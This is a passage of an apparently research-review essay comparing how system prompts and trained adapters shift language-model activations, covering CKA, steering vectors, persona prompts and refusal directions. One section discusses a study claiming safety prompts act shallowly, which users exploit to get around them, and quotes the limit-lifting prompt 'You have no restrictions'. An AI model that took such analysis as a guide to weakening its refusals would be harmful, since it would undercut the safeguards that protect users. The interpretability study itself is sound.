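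One feature of the adapters' arrangement didn't appear in the prompt shifts. The project had found a large gap among the adapters, a combination of traits unusually far from every single trait. The same combination of prompt shifts was 47.8 degrees from its nearest trait, compared with 47.7 degrees for combinations with shuffled coefficients, so prompting alone would not have revealed the gap.

### The wording of the replies

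The project's second average, over the tokens of the user's question, doesn't depend on how the model words its replies. As the persona-curvature wiki shows, the agreement is much weaker there:

| Measure at layer 16 | Over the reply | Over the question |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of A relative to P | 1.01 | 0.26 |
| Mean cosine of P and A, same trait | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Mean cosine of P and A, different traits | 0.34 | 0.12 |
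| Median share of P delivered | 62% | 5% |
| Adapter variation within the prompts' top 5 directions | 41% | 13% |
| Adapter variation within the prompts' top 40 directions | 64% | 29% |
| Correlation between the two arrangements of traits | 0.78 | 0.42 |

The arrangements of the traits under prompts and adapters have a correlation of 0.42 over the question, so some of the agreement exists before the model has written anything. A sceptic can still conclude that most of the agreement over the reply comes from its wording. But prompts and adapters are likely to agree less over the question anyway, because preference training scores only the replies and so puts little pressure on how the model processes a question. Traces of the constitution's words in P also lower the agreement there.

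Layer 0 gives a more precise check because the residual stream there contains only each token's starting vector, before attention or the adapter has had any effect. A shift over the reply at this layer can therefore come only from a change in the words the model wrote. The adapter shifts there were already 1.16 times as long as the prompt shifts, so training changed the wording of the replies at least as much as prompting did.

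At layer 0, the prompts' arrangement of traits also had a correlation of 0.52 with the weight changes, compared with 0.71 at layer 16 and a maximum of 0.78 at layer 19, according to the method notes in the persona-curvature wiki. Word choice alone thus accounts for a substantial part of the match between the prompts and the adapters' weights. The correlation is higher at later layers, but those layers also process the same words, so the increase isn't a clean measure of a trait representation. Teacher forcing would separate the effect of word choice from that of a trait representation.

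### An adapter and a prompt at the same time

The project also tested prompts and adapters together, running adapters for 16 traits (three from each of the Big Five dimensions, plus "bold") under each of the 16 traits' constitutions, for 256 combinations. The persona-curvature wiki's *Adapter x constitution, 16 x 16* measures the result along the direction of a trait's own prompt shift, after removing the shared shifts. On this scale, the prompt alone scores 1.00.

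By this measure, an adapter alone scored 0.70. An adapter and a prompt for the same trait scored 1.18 together, less than the 1.70 they would have scored if their effects had added up.

The matched pairs' shortfall from addition is poor evidence that the prompt and the adapter act through a shared mechanism that was already close to its limit, because pairs of unrelated traits fell short too. For the 204 pairs from different dimensions, the best fit to the combined shift was 0.68 times the adapter's shift plus 0.62 times the prompt's. Applying these fractions to a matched pair gives 0.68 × 0.70 + 0.62 × 1.00, or about 1.10. The matched pairs shifted slightly more than this, so their shortfall was no larger than expected for unrelated traits.

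Measured over the user's question, the effects came much closer to adding up, with best-fit fractions of 0.96 for the adapter and 0.92 for the prompt. The loss appears only once the model is writing. This may be because replies were limited to 96 tokens, so a model that is both fretful and intellectual has less room to express each trait.

#### How the prompt stopped winning

Twenty-two of the combinations paired an adapter with a constitution from the opposite end of the same dimension, such as an anxious adapter with a relaxed prompt. The project's first analysis measured the combined shift's cosine with the prompt's shift and its cosine with the adapter's shift. The cosine with the prompt's shift was higher in 16 of the 22 combinations, which suggested that a system prompt largely overrides a trained trait. If each comparison were a coin flip, the prompt's cosine would be higher in at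 least 16 of them only about one time in 40.

However, the vectors still contained the shared shifts, and any two of them had a cosine of about 0.8. The cosines mostly compared the effect of having a system prompt with the effect of having an adapter. Suppose each shift has three numbers, and only the last depends on the trait, positive for organised and negative for disorganised. Let the organised prompt's shift be (4, 0, 1), the disorganised adapter's (2, 2, −1) and the combined shift (5, 1, −0.5). The combined shift's trait number, −0.5, is closer to the adapter's −1 than to the prompt's 1. But because of the first two numbers, the combined shift has a higher cosine with the prompt's shift (0.92) than with the adapter's (0.81).

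After removing the shared shifts, the project found that the prompt won 8 of the 22 pairs. This isn't enough to show that the adapter wins overall, because 22 fair coin flips give eight heads or fewer about one time in seven. The pairs also aren't independent, since they reuse the same few adapters and constitutions.

The combined shifts scored 0.50 along the prompt's trait and 0.52 along the adapter's. The adapter started from 0.70, so it kept about three quarters of its effect while the prompt kept half, although the project describes both traits as carried at half strength. Both scores are positive, which would be impossible if the two traits had exactly opposite directions, so "anxious" and "relaxed" may not be opposites in the residual stream even though they are in English.

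The pairs differed widely, which the averages don't show. With the disorganised adapter and the organised prompt, the combined shift was 0.82 along the prompt's trait and −0.17 along the adapter's, so the prompt clearly dominated. With the anxious adapter and the relaxed prompt, the combined shift had a cosine of 0.83 with the adapter's shift and 0.35 with the prompt's.

Nobody judged how the model behaved in any of the 256 combinations, and the project saved only two replies from each. An average shift halfway between anxious and relaxed could come from mildly anxious replies to every question, or from very anxious replies to half the questions and fully relaxed replies to the rest.

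### The same text on both sides

P and A both come from the same constitution, A by way of the teacher's replies, so some agreement between them is built into the design. This limits the broad claim that the model has its own representation of insecurity, which prompting and training both draw on, but doesn't undermine the narrower claim that training on a constitution's data partly reproduces the effect of the constitution as a prompt. To test the broad claim, the project could use one author's description of insecurity as the prompt and train the model on replies that another author wrote without seeing it. The project's draft acknowledges that independent constitutions and new questions would make a stronger test.

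The draft also describes two sets of control adapters. One set was trained with the preferred and rejected replies swapped in half of each trait's pairs, and its weights showed no structure related to the traits. The other set was trained on intact datasets, each labeled with another trait's name. Its weights had plenty of structure, but it matched the names only at chance level. When the adapters were matched to the traits in their data instead, the original structure returned almost exactly. These results show that the adapters follow their data closely and that the training procedure alone doesn't create the arrangement of traits, but the arrangement may already be in the training text.

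An earlier experiment supports this suspicion. The persona-curvature wiki's *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* describes 100 adapters for an older, smaller model, one for each of 100 adjectives that psychologists use as markers of the Big Five. The project compared the adapters' weights with a baseline that involved no training. To build the baseline, it used a small embedding model, a separate network that turns a text into a vector representing its meaning, on the training replies. For each trait, it subtracted the average vector of the rejected replies from that of the preferred ones.

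These text vectors arranged the traits almost as the adapters' weights did, with a correlation of 0.91 after both were centred. The text also recovered the Big Five about as well as the weights did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.85 is conventionally a fair one, the weights averaged 0.750 over the five dimensions and the text averaged 0.731. When the project repeated the test with Qwen3-4B adapters trained on the same text, the weights scored 0.742. The project had wrongly predicted that the text would fail to place opposite traits apart.

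The embedding model doesn't use Qwen's weights, so this arrangement can't be evidence of anything particular to Qwen. The correlation of about 0.7 between prompts and weight changes in Qwen3.5-4B may also come from the text, since the constitutions and the training replies describe the same traits in English. The controls that the persona-curvature wiki lists for the activation runs all shuffle or randomise something, and none embeds the text. But the text baseline doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the traits, because a model that learned about people from text should arrange traits much as text does.

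The same baseline can't account for the cosine of 0.60 between P and A, because an embedding model's vectors don't share coordinates with Qwen's residual stream. The wording of the replies is still the main alternative explanation for that result.

### A study in which training separated models more

Persona-curvature found that prompts and adapters move activations about equally far, but a study of brain activity seems to contradict this. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made six "expert" versions of each of three models, for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. They made each version twice, once with a system prompt that named the domain and asked the model to focus on it, and once with a LoRA adapter trained on text from the domain.

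The researchers then gave each expert the stories and passages that volunteers had heard or read in a brain scanner, and used its activations to predict the volunteers' brain activity. Prompted and trained experts both tended to predict activity relatively well in the brain regions associated with their own domain. This was true on average in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and the effect was statistically significant in 12. Neither method was consistently better. Sourati and colleagues suggest that specialisation strengthens something the model already represents, since a prompt changes no weights but works about as well as training.

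However, the activations of the six fine-tuned experts were 1.4 to 6.8 times as dissimilar from one another as those of the prompted experts, and this gap grew in deeper layers.

#### What the dissimilarity measure leaves out

The two projects measured different things. Sourati and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models place the same texts relative to one another. Let X and Y be tables of the two models' activations, with one row per text, after subtracting the mean of each column. In its usual linear form, the measure is:

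CKA(X, Y) = |XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|)

Here |·| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the models differ only by a rotation or a change of scale, and lower if they arrange the texts differently.

CKA subtracts the column means, which removes any vector that a model adds to every text. P and A measure exactly this kind of equal shift, across questions. Suppose a model has one activation, with values of 1, 2 and 3 for three texts. A prompt that changes them to 11, 12 and 13 produces an average shift of 10, but the CKA with the original is still 1. Training that changes them to 3, 1 and 2 produces an average shift of 0 and a CKA of 0.25.

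The mathematics of attention gives a reason to expect this pattern. In the one-layer formula o′ = (1 − α)o + αv, a single prompt token that gets the same attention from every text only rescales the activations and adds a constant, and neither change affects CKA. Training can rearrange the texts relative to one another, but in a deep model a prompt can too, so the formula makes a difference in CKA plausible but not certain. Doimo and colleagues likewise found that clusters differed between prompting and fine-tuning.

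Sourati and colleagues also trained each expert on a different collection of text, while all the persona-curvature adapters started from the same random values and trained on replies to the same 445 questions. Different training text can make models differ for reasons unrelated to their expertise. As a control, Sourati and colleagues trained adapters on text in altered styles, such as pirate English. These adapters differed from one another nearly four times as much as the experts did, but their differences didn't match the brain regions. Fine-tuned experts whose brain predictions differed more also tended to match the expected regions less well, with a correlation of −0.55. A larger difference therefore doesn't mean that training taught the model more about the domain.

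So the results are compatible. Running both measures on one set of models would show whether training rearranges the questions more than prompting does, even when the average shifts are equally long. This would be quick, since the running time for all 134 adapters is 37 minutes, according to the persona-curvature wiki.

One result suggests that prompting and training differ in more than the amount of separation. On the story datasets, the prompted spatial experts matched their expected brain regions well, while the fine-tuned spatial experts were at chance on average. For the numerical experts, training did better than prompting. Overall, the two methods performed about equally well. This pattern could reflect a difference between prompts and weights, or only that the prompt was better chosen for the spatial domain and the training text for the numerical one.

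### Traces of the training data

The adapter shift may also include effects of narrow training that have little to do with a character. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, such as false facts about baking or bad financial advice, with their originals. The researchers measured the average change in activations on the first five tokens of random, unrelated web text. When they added this change to the fine-tuned model's activations during generation, the model wrote text that resembled its fine-tuning data.

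They also gave the results to a language model acting as an investigator, which correctly identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example has the same theme, the model can improve on all of them by adding one vector to its activations, whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along that vector with the original model's. Predictions on the training data got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two.

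The persona-curvature adapters seem likely to show the same effect, because all 445 preferred replies for a trait come from one character, and a constant push towards that character helps with every one of them. A is an average over questions, so it is good at detecting such a push. This may be a real similarity between a prompt and a narrow adapter, but it might not extend to the broad training that turns a language model into an assistant. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind from chat training. The 62% from persona-curvature could therefore be too high for ordinary post-training, which has many aims.

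Mixing ordinary web text into the training data reduced the traces a lot, even with one ordinary example for every ten narrow ones. In some cases, the model also learned the intended facts less well. Weaker learning may therefore explain part of the reduction, so a fair test has to compare models that behave alike.

### Similar behaviour from different training

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made that kind of comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have an unusual behaviour so that they can test methods for detecting it. Each model learned one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the versions showed it at similar rates.

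They then tried to identify the quirks from the activations. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It succeeded in 41% of tests on directly trained models and 16% of tests on models that had learned the quirk from another model's replies. Among the directly trained models, quirks were usually hardest to identify when the researchers had worked them into the developer's own preference-training data. The order of the training examples made little difference, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the results.

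The study gives mixed support for the advice to mix in unrelated data. With equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. The models had only about a billion parameters, and the researchers didn't measure the cosine between training methods. Still, if two models that behave alike differ this much in what the oracle can detect from their activations, the training shift A probably depends on the training method as well as the behaviour.

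Persona-curvature's own adapters provide some evidence of this. According to the project's draft, first-stage adapters for opposite traits had a mean weight cosine of −0.08. Second-stage adapters, trained on the model's own reflections and conversations, had a mean of +0.12, because they had all learned to make the model talk about itself in the first person. The rejected replies in the first stage came from a character with the opposite trait, which would naturally push the adapters for opposite traits apart. The activation comparison used only first-stage adapters, so its results may partly reflect this choice.

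To judge whether a cosine of 0.60 between P and A is high, researchers would need to know how similar the shifts are between two trained versions of the same trait. They could train insecurity in several ways, match the versions for behaviour and measure the cosines between their shifts. If these were around 0.65, prompting would be nearly as close to training as one kind of training is to another. If they were around 0.95, a cosine of 0.60 would point to a real difference between prompting and training. The cosine between two paraphrases of the insecure constitution would give a similar reference point for prompts.

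## Whether a prompt's effect is a single direction

The prompt shift P is a difference between averages, so a prompt has one even if it moves the activations differently for every question. The more alike the individual shifts are, the more of the prompt's effect P captures.

Write d_q for the shift on question q, so that P is the mean of all the d_q. P then accounts for this share of their squared length:

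share = |P|² / (mean over q of |d_q|²)

If the shifts on two questions are (3, 1) and (3, −1), P is (3, 0) and the share is 9/10. If they are (1, 3) and (1, −3), P is (1, 0) and the share is 1/10.

P can be stable and still have a low share, because averaging hides the differences between questions. In the persona-curvature project, the average prompt shifts from two sets of 32 questions had a cosine of 0.96. Let v be the mean squared distance between a single question's shift and P, divided by |P|². Averaging over 32 questions divides v by 32 if the questions deviate from P independently, so the cosine between the two averages should be about 1/(1 + v/32). A cosine of 0.96 gives a v of about 1.33 and a share of 1/(1 + v), or 43%. More than half of a constitution's effect on a typical question, measured by squared length, would then be specific to that question, though some of this may only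 reflect the wording of individual replies.

What P leaves out matters little if a prompt shifts every text in the same direction but by different amounts, because P still gives that direction. If the prompt shifts different texts in different directions, no single vector can reproduce its effect.

### Five ways to map one prompt onto another

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested how complicated a prompt's effect is. They gave a model the same texts or images under two prompts, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the input. Each text gives one point under each prompt, so the 1,920 short stories form two clouds of 1,920 points each.

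They then looked for a single rule that would move every point in the first cloud to its partner in the second. They tried five kinds of rule, each more flexible than the one before. Here x is a point in the first cloud, a is the centre of that cloud and b is the centre of the second:

| Map | Formula | What it can do to the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | b + (x − a) | Slide it, without turning it or changing its shape |
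| Rotation and uniform scaling | b + cQ(x − a) | Also turn or mirror it, and enlarge or shrink it evenly |
| Axis-wise scaling | b + DQ(x − a) | Also stretch it by a different amount along each coordinate axis |
| Affine | b + M(x − a) | Also stretch it along any other direction, or slant it |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Also bend it |

Q is a rotation or reflection, c is a number, D contains one stretching factor per axis, M is any matrix and g is a small neural network. The translation adds the vector b − a to every point. This vector is the same kind as P, except that it comes from comparing two prompts instead of a prompt and no prompt.

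Shifting every story's activations by the same vector may not be enough to reproduce the effect of changing the prompt. Suppose each story's activations are two numbers, the first depending on its topic and the second on its emotion. Under the topic prompt, the joyful career story is at (0, 0), the joyful travel story at (4, 0), the sad career story at (0, 1) and the sad travel story at (4, 1), so stories on the same topic are close together. Under the emotion prompt, the same stories are at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 4), so stories with the same emotion are close together.

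Sliding, turning and uniform scaling keep the ratios between distances, so they would leave the stories grouped by topic. Shrinking the first axis to a quarter of its length and stretching the second to four times its length gives the right arrangement. If topic and emotion ran along diagonals instead of the coordinate axes, the same change would need an affine map.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map on four fifths of the material and measured how much of the prompt's effect it predicted on the rest. They did this at every layer of three language models and three models that also read images. Translation explained the most. The affine map added the next largest amount, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear map each added little. This order held for all six kinds of prompt pair, including pairs whose first prompt was irrelevant to the text.

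So one vector describes much of what these prompts did. But translation dominated most in the early layers, where switching prompts changed the activations by no more than about 1% of their squared length. In the last layers, the change was 10% to 100%, and the more flexible maps contributed more. For Llama 3 8B, maps fitted to a reworded emotion prompt predicted the original prompt's activations nearly as well as maps fitted to the original, except in the earliest layers, where the vector probably depends partly on the exact words of the instruction.

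The small gain from the nonlinear map is also only a lower limit, as Cheng and Kriegeskorte acknowledge. They fitted a network with one hidden layer to fewer than 2,000 examples, so a larger network with more data might have produced a larger gain.

### Patching the maps back in

A map can explain most of the change in the activations and still miss the part that affects behaviour. Cheng and Kriegeskorte therefore ran the model under the first prompt, replaced the last input token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model answer. For comparison, they also patched in the real activation from the second prompt. The first prompt's text stayed in the context in both cases.

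Translation alone often moved the answers towards the second prompt's task, and each more flexible map generally brought them closer. Translation and rotation can't change how the texts are arranged relative to one another, so recovering the second prompt's arrangement required a more flexible map. Axis-wise scaling recovered only part of it. The affine map came close, and the nonlinear map improved on it by less than the affine map had improved on axis-wise scaling.

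A single vector can miss differences between photographs, as LLaVA-OneVision's answers show. The first prompt was "What is 2+2?" and the second was "How many people are in this image?". Without patching, the model answered "4". For four of the photographs, patching in the real activation from the counting prompt gave "two", "0", "0" and "five". Translation alone, which adds a single vector, gave "two" for all four. Translation combined with rotation and uniform scaling gave "two", "zero", "0" and "five".

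Translation had made the model give a count, but always the same one. The rotation was also the same for every photograph, so it couldn't have supplied the correct counts. Those must have come from the activation it was applied to, or from later layers attending to the image again.

Translation did better when the two prompts were more alike. When the first prompt asked whether there were people in the image, translation produced "five" and "four" where the real activation did, but left the answer as "no" for photographs without people. Another model, Qwen3-VL, mostly kept answering that there were people until the researchers used an affine map. These are selected examples, but they suggest that how well a single vector works depends on both the model and the pair of prompts.

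The same could be true of a character. A constant push might make all of a model's replies more anxious, while a change in arrangement could make the model more anxious about criticism in particular. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results don't settle this, because they tested questions about texts and images, not characters, and changed only one token at one layer. Comparing P and A can't settle it either, because both are translations. To test this, researchers could fit the other four maps to a prompt and to an adapter.

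### A measure that ignores a common vector

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied prompts with a measure that excludes translation. They tested 20 system prompts on 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each of 100 queries, they compared every layer's activations with and without the system prompt.

Usama and Chang used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Sourati and colleagues had applied to expert models, to compare the arrangement of a query's tokens with and without the prompt. A lower CKA means that the prompt rearranged the tokens more. They count a layer as affected if its CKA, averaged over the queries, is below 0.95, and they call the percentage of affected layers the prompt's penetration.

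The averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters differed widely by type of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Example | Mean penetration |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
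| Minimal | "You are an AI." | 4.9% |

Larger models showed the same gap. In Llama 3.1 70B, penetration was 81.5% for persona prompts and 9.1% for safety prompts.

A classifier could nevertheless identify the type of prompt from the activations, with a mean accuracy of 97.8%. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety prompts at every layer without acting on them deeply. They suggest this is why users can so often get around safety instructions.

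### Are safety prompts shallow?

CKA stays at 1 if a prompt only adds the same vector to every token's activations, or only rotates and evenly scales them. These are the first two of Cheng and Kriegeskorte's maps, which together explained much of the change in their experiments. A safety prompt that shifted every token's activations equally towards refusal could therefore have a strong effect on behaviour and a penetration of zero.

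Some evidence suggests that safety prompts work roughly this way. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that safety prompts moved query representations in a direction that made refusal more likely overall, but didn't clearly help models recognise harmful queries. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in behaviour. The wording of the system prompt had a larger and more consistent effect on how readily a model refused than on how well its refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones.

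Suppose a model gives each request a harm score and refuses at 4 or above. Three harmless requests score 1, 2 and 3, and three harmful ones score 3, 4 and 5. The model refuses two of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. If a safety prompt adds 1 to every score, the model refuses all three harmful requests and one harmless one. The prompt changes which requests the model refuses without changing the differences between their scores.

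*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding a refusal vector directly generally raised refusal rates, though by very different amounts in different model families. The study also separated a direction for refusing unsafe requests from one for refusing when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. In a matched pair of prompts, adding either direction shifted the model's stated reason for refusing to match that direction. Even refusal may therefore involve more than one direction.

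CKA may have missed a large effect in Usama and Chang's experiments, but this isn't proven. They compared tokens within a query, so CKA would miss only the part of the prompt's effect that is the same at every token. Their classifier results fit this explanation, because the classifier used the difference between activations with and without the prompt, which includes the common vector that CKA removes. A prompt that added only a common vector would be easy to classify and would leave CKA at 1. Usama and Chang take this same pattern as evidence that models don't act deeply on safety prompts.

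Usama and Chang checked CKA against two other measures. Procrustes distance had a correlation of 0.99 with CKA, but in its usual form it also ignores translation and rotation, as CKA does. The ordinary cosine between all the activations with and without the prompt, which would normally change if the prompt added the same vector to every activation, had a correlation of only 0.03 with CKA. Usama and Chang treat the cosine as a negative control, but the low correlation could also mean that CKA misses much of what the prompts changed.

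The classifier's accuracy is hard to interpret. It comes from five-fold cross-validation on 1,900 examples, made by combining 100 queries with each of 19 prompts. The paper doesn't say whether all the examples from a given prompt were kept in the same fold, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the 19 prompts instead of their categories.

The experiments also barely tested safety behaviour. The 100 queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, so an instruction to refuse requests about violence should have little effect on the responses. To check that the affected layers matter, Usama and Chang replaced layer activations with those from runs without a system prompt. They used ten Python programming questions and measured the share of output lines that looked like code. In 16 of 17 models, replacing the five most affected layers changed this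 share more than replacing the five least affected ones. But undoing a large change should have a larger effect than undoing a small one anyway, and the test didn't measure refusals.

The paper concludes that restrictive safety prompts and "You have no restrictions" engage identical pathways because their CKA profiles across layers had a mean correlation of 0.997. But a profile records only how much each layer changed, so two prompts could have the same profile even if one pushed the model towards refusal and the other pushed it equally hard away. The permissive prompt is also one of the four in the safety category, so the figure of 7.3% includes it.

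The 0.95 threshold also counts many layers as unaffected when their CKA is far outside the noise. CKA between two halves of the data under the same prompt averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Usama and Chang say this puts 0.95 about 300 standard deviations below the average, but (0.997 − 0.95)/0.003 is about 16. A layer with a CKA of 0.96 would count as unaffected despite being about 12 standard deviations below the average. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increases the lowest overall penetration among the 14 models from 3.6% to 10.3%, and the highest from 68.8% to 81.8%.

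The high penetration of persona prompts is more informative. A common vector can't produce it, so these prompts must have changed how tokens relate to one another. The writing style they ask for may explain this more than the character they assign. Telling the model to be a Shakespearean actor and answer in iambic pentameter gave 61.2% penetration, while the kindergarten teacher prompt gave 36.2%. The average was lower still for the domain prompts, which also assign a role, such as lawyer or chef, but don't ask for an unusual way of writing.

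### Different strengths at different tokens

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured a prompt's effect one token at a time. They had a model write a reply under an instruction to show a trait such as sycophancy. They then ran the model on that same reply with and without the instruction and took the difference in activations at each token. This difference is the teacher-forced shift before averaging over the tokens.

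The instruction changed some tokens a lot and others hardly at all. Its effects were stronger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become either more or less sycophantic. Averaging the shift over all tokens hides this variation. If a prompt moves 2 tokens out of 20 by 10 units in some direction and leaves the rest alone, the average shift is 1 unit. The average has the right direction, but adding 1 unit to every token would be too weak at the 2 tokens the prompt moved and unnecessary at the other 18.

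Heyman and Vandeputte therefore built a steering method that keeps one direction z but varies its strength. It replaces each token's activation x_i with:

x_i + α λ(x_i) z, where λ(x_i) = max(0, w · x_i + k)

Training sets z, w and k, and the researcher chooses the overall strength α. If w · x_i + k is 2 at one token and −1 at another, the method adds 2αz at the first and nothing at the second. The main version of the training minimized the difference between the steered and prompted activations, using only replies in which the prompt had worked.

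They compared this with constant steering for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Stronger steering tends to make replies less coherent, so they compared trait scores at the level of coherence that prompting gave. These are the averages, out of 100:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
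| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

A persona vector is usually computed as a difference of means, and this method did worst on all three models. Another constant vector at the same layer, trained to imitate the prompt, scored 14 to 29 points higher. The difference of means therefore changes behaviour but is not the best single vector for reproducing the prompt's effect.

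Varying the steering strength across tokens helped a lot when the researchers steered one layer but made little difference when they steered every layer. This may be because later layers redistribute the effect of constant steering to the tokens where it matters. After constant steering, the pattern across tokens in later layers began to resemble the one the prompt produces.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how closely the steered activations matched the prompted ones. They divided the size of the mismatch by the size of the prompt's effect, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than not steering. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the methods that steered one layer scored above 1 at that layer. These methods moved behaviour towards the trait while moving the layer's activations further from the prompted state, though the match improved in later layers. Successful steering is therefore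 poor evidence that a vector reproduces a prompt's internal effect.

The token-specific method did much better when it steered every layer. From layer 10 onwards, its activations were closer to the prompt's than those from a differently worded instruction for the same trait. This is good evidence that a fairly simple mechanism can imitate a trait instruction. It doesn't show that the prompt's total effect at a given layer is a single direction, because the method adds a new vector at each layer and the model transforms the vectors added earlier.

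Several formatting instructions were harder to imitate, and training barely reduced the mismatch for them. On Gemma 2 9B, the best steering method followed 71.9% of instructions, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Five of the twelve types of instruction contained a detail such as the number of sections to write. One vector for "use several sections" can't specify how many, much as one vector in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiment gave the same count for every photograph. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method so far covers single instructions and not full system prompts. A 150-word constitution with several habits that depend on the situation could be closer to these harder instructions.

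### Adding a persona to a task

A system prompt usually has to combine with a task. If a persona's effect is one vector, the same vector should add to the task's effect, whatever the task. *As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026) tested this with prompts such as "As Karl Marx, recommend a book". For each combination, it also ran a neutral prompt, the persona with a neutral task, and the task with a neutral persona ("a thoughtful person").

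Suppose the neutral prompt gives the activation (1, 1), the persona alone gives (3, 1) and the task alone gives (1, 4). The persona's effect is (2, 0) and the task's is (0, 3), so adding both to the neutral activation predicts (3, 4) for the full prompt. If the real activation is (3.5, 4), the remaining (0.5, 0) is an interaction between persona and task.

Xu replaced the real activation at the last token of the full prompt with the predicted one, and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the next ten tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the median KL divergence was 0.0004 at layer 6 and 0.033 at layer 10, but rose to 1.371 at layer 18. The predictions also worked well at the first two tokens of the reply, and with longer descriptions of eight professions. Near the start of an answer, persona and task therefore combine almost additively in the early and middle layers.

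However, the full prompt still contained the persona's description, so later layers and later tokens could attend to it again. To test how much this matters, Xu counted how many 80-token replies used words typical of the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer. These words appeared in 16 of 24 replies with the full prompt and 14 with the predicted activation. They still appeared in 15 when he subtracted the persona's effect from the same activation, but in only 1 when he removed the description from the prompt. Since subtracting the persona's effect barely changed the count, the similar results for the full prompt and the predicted activation are weak support for the additive account.

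Xu then tried to replace the description with the vector. He changed the persona in the prompt to "a thoughtful person" and patched in the predicted activation for the full prompt at the last token. The median divergence from the real persona's next ten tokens fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Patching at several layers did no better than 2.81. Even the real activation from the full prompt reduced it only to 2.64, so errors in the additive prediction can't be the main problem. Xu concludes that the model keeps attending to the persona's description as it writes, so changing the activation at one token can't replace the description.

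This seems to conflict with Heyman and Vandeputte's results, where steering matched a prompt over whole replies, but they steered at every token of the reply, while Xu changed only the last token of the prompt. Cheng and Kriegeskorte also changed only that token, but their tasks often needed only a one-word answer.

A constitution and an adapter both act throughout a reply, because later tokens keep attending to the constitution and the adapter's weights process every token. Patching one position would probably understate the effect of either, so a causal comparison should add P or A at every token of the reply and check whether varying the strength from token to token improves the match.

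## Whether a direction found with prompts controls behaviour and holds elsewhere

A direction in a model's activations may track a property of the prompt, even on new texts, without affecting what the model writes. Similarly, a car's speedometer needle follows its speed, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster. A direction that does change behaviour may do so only in the setting where researchers found it, such as one style of prompt or the ordinary assistant character.

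### A direction that tracks the prompt but not the choice

People with a paper loss, such as shares that have fallen in value but haven't been sold, often take more risk to win the money back. Once the loss is realized, they tend to take less. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether language models show this "realization effect" and whether an internal direction is responsible for how they bet.

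They first asked 25 models to bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs after various gains and losses. How the outcome was described affected the bets, but not in the way it does for people. For example, the models bet more after larger realized losses, while people bet less.

Walsh and Barkett then wrote pairs of prompts that described an outcome as either still open or settled. They ran 756 pairs through Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average activation for the open versions from the average for the settled ones. They tested this direction on pairs not used to compute it. The settled version scored higher along the direction in 91% of 756 new pairs, 93% of 28 pairs written by another model (DeepSeek), and 81% of 324 pairs about betting and investment, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

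The direction therefore generalises well to new prompts, but it did not help predict bets. Within a pair, the gap along the direction had a correlation of only 0.07 with the difference between the two bets. Across all prompts, bets were about 84 francs larger for each standard deviation increase in score. This fell to 5 francs, indistinguishable from zero, once Walsh and Barkett accounted for other features of the prompts, such as their subject and the amount of money involved.

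In the steering test, they added the direction at several strengths while Gemma answered 648 betting and investment prompts. If the direction controlled risk-taking, pushing towards "settled" and towards "open" should have moved the bets in opposite ways. Instead, the average bet rose slightly in both cases, by 12 francs when they pushed towards "open" and by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "settled". The median change was zero at every strength.

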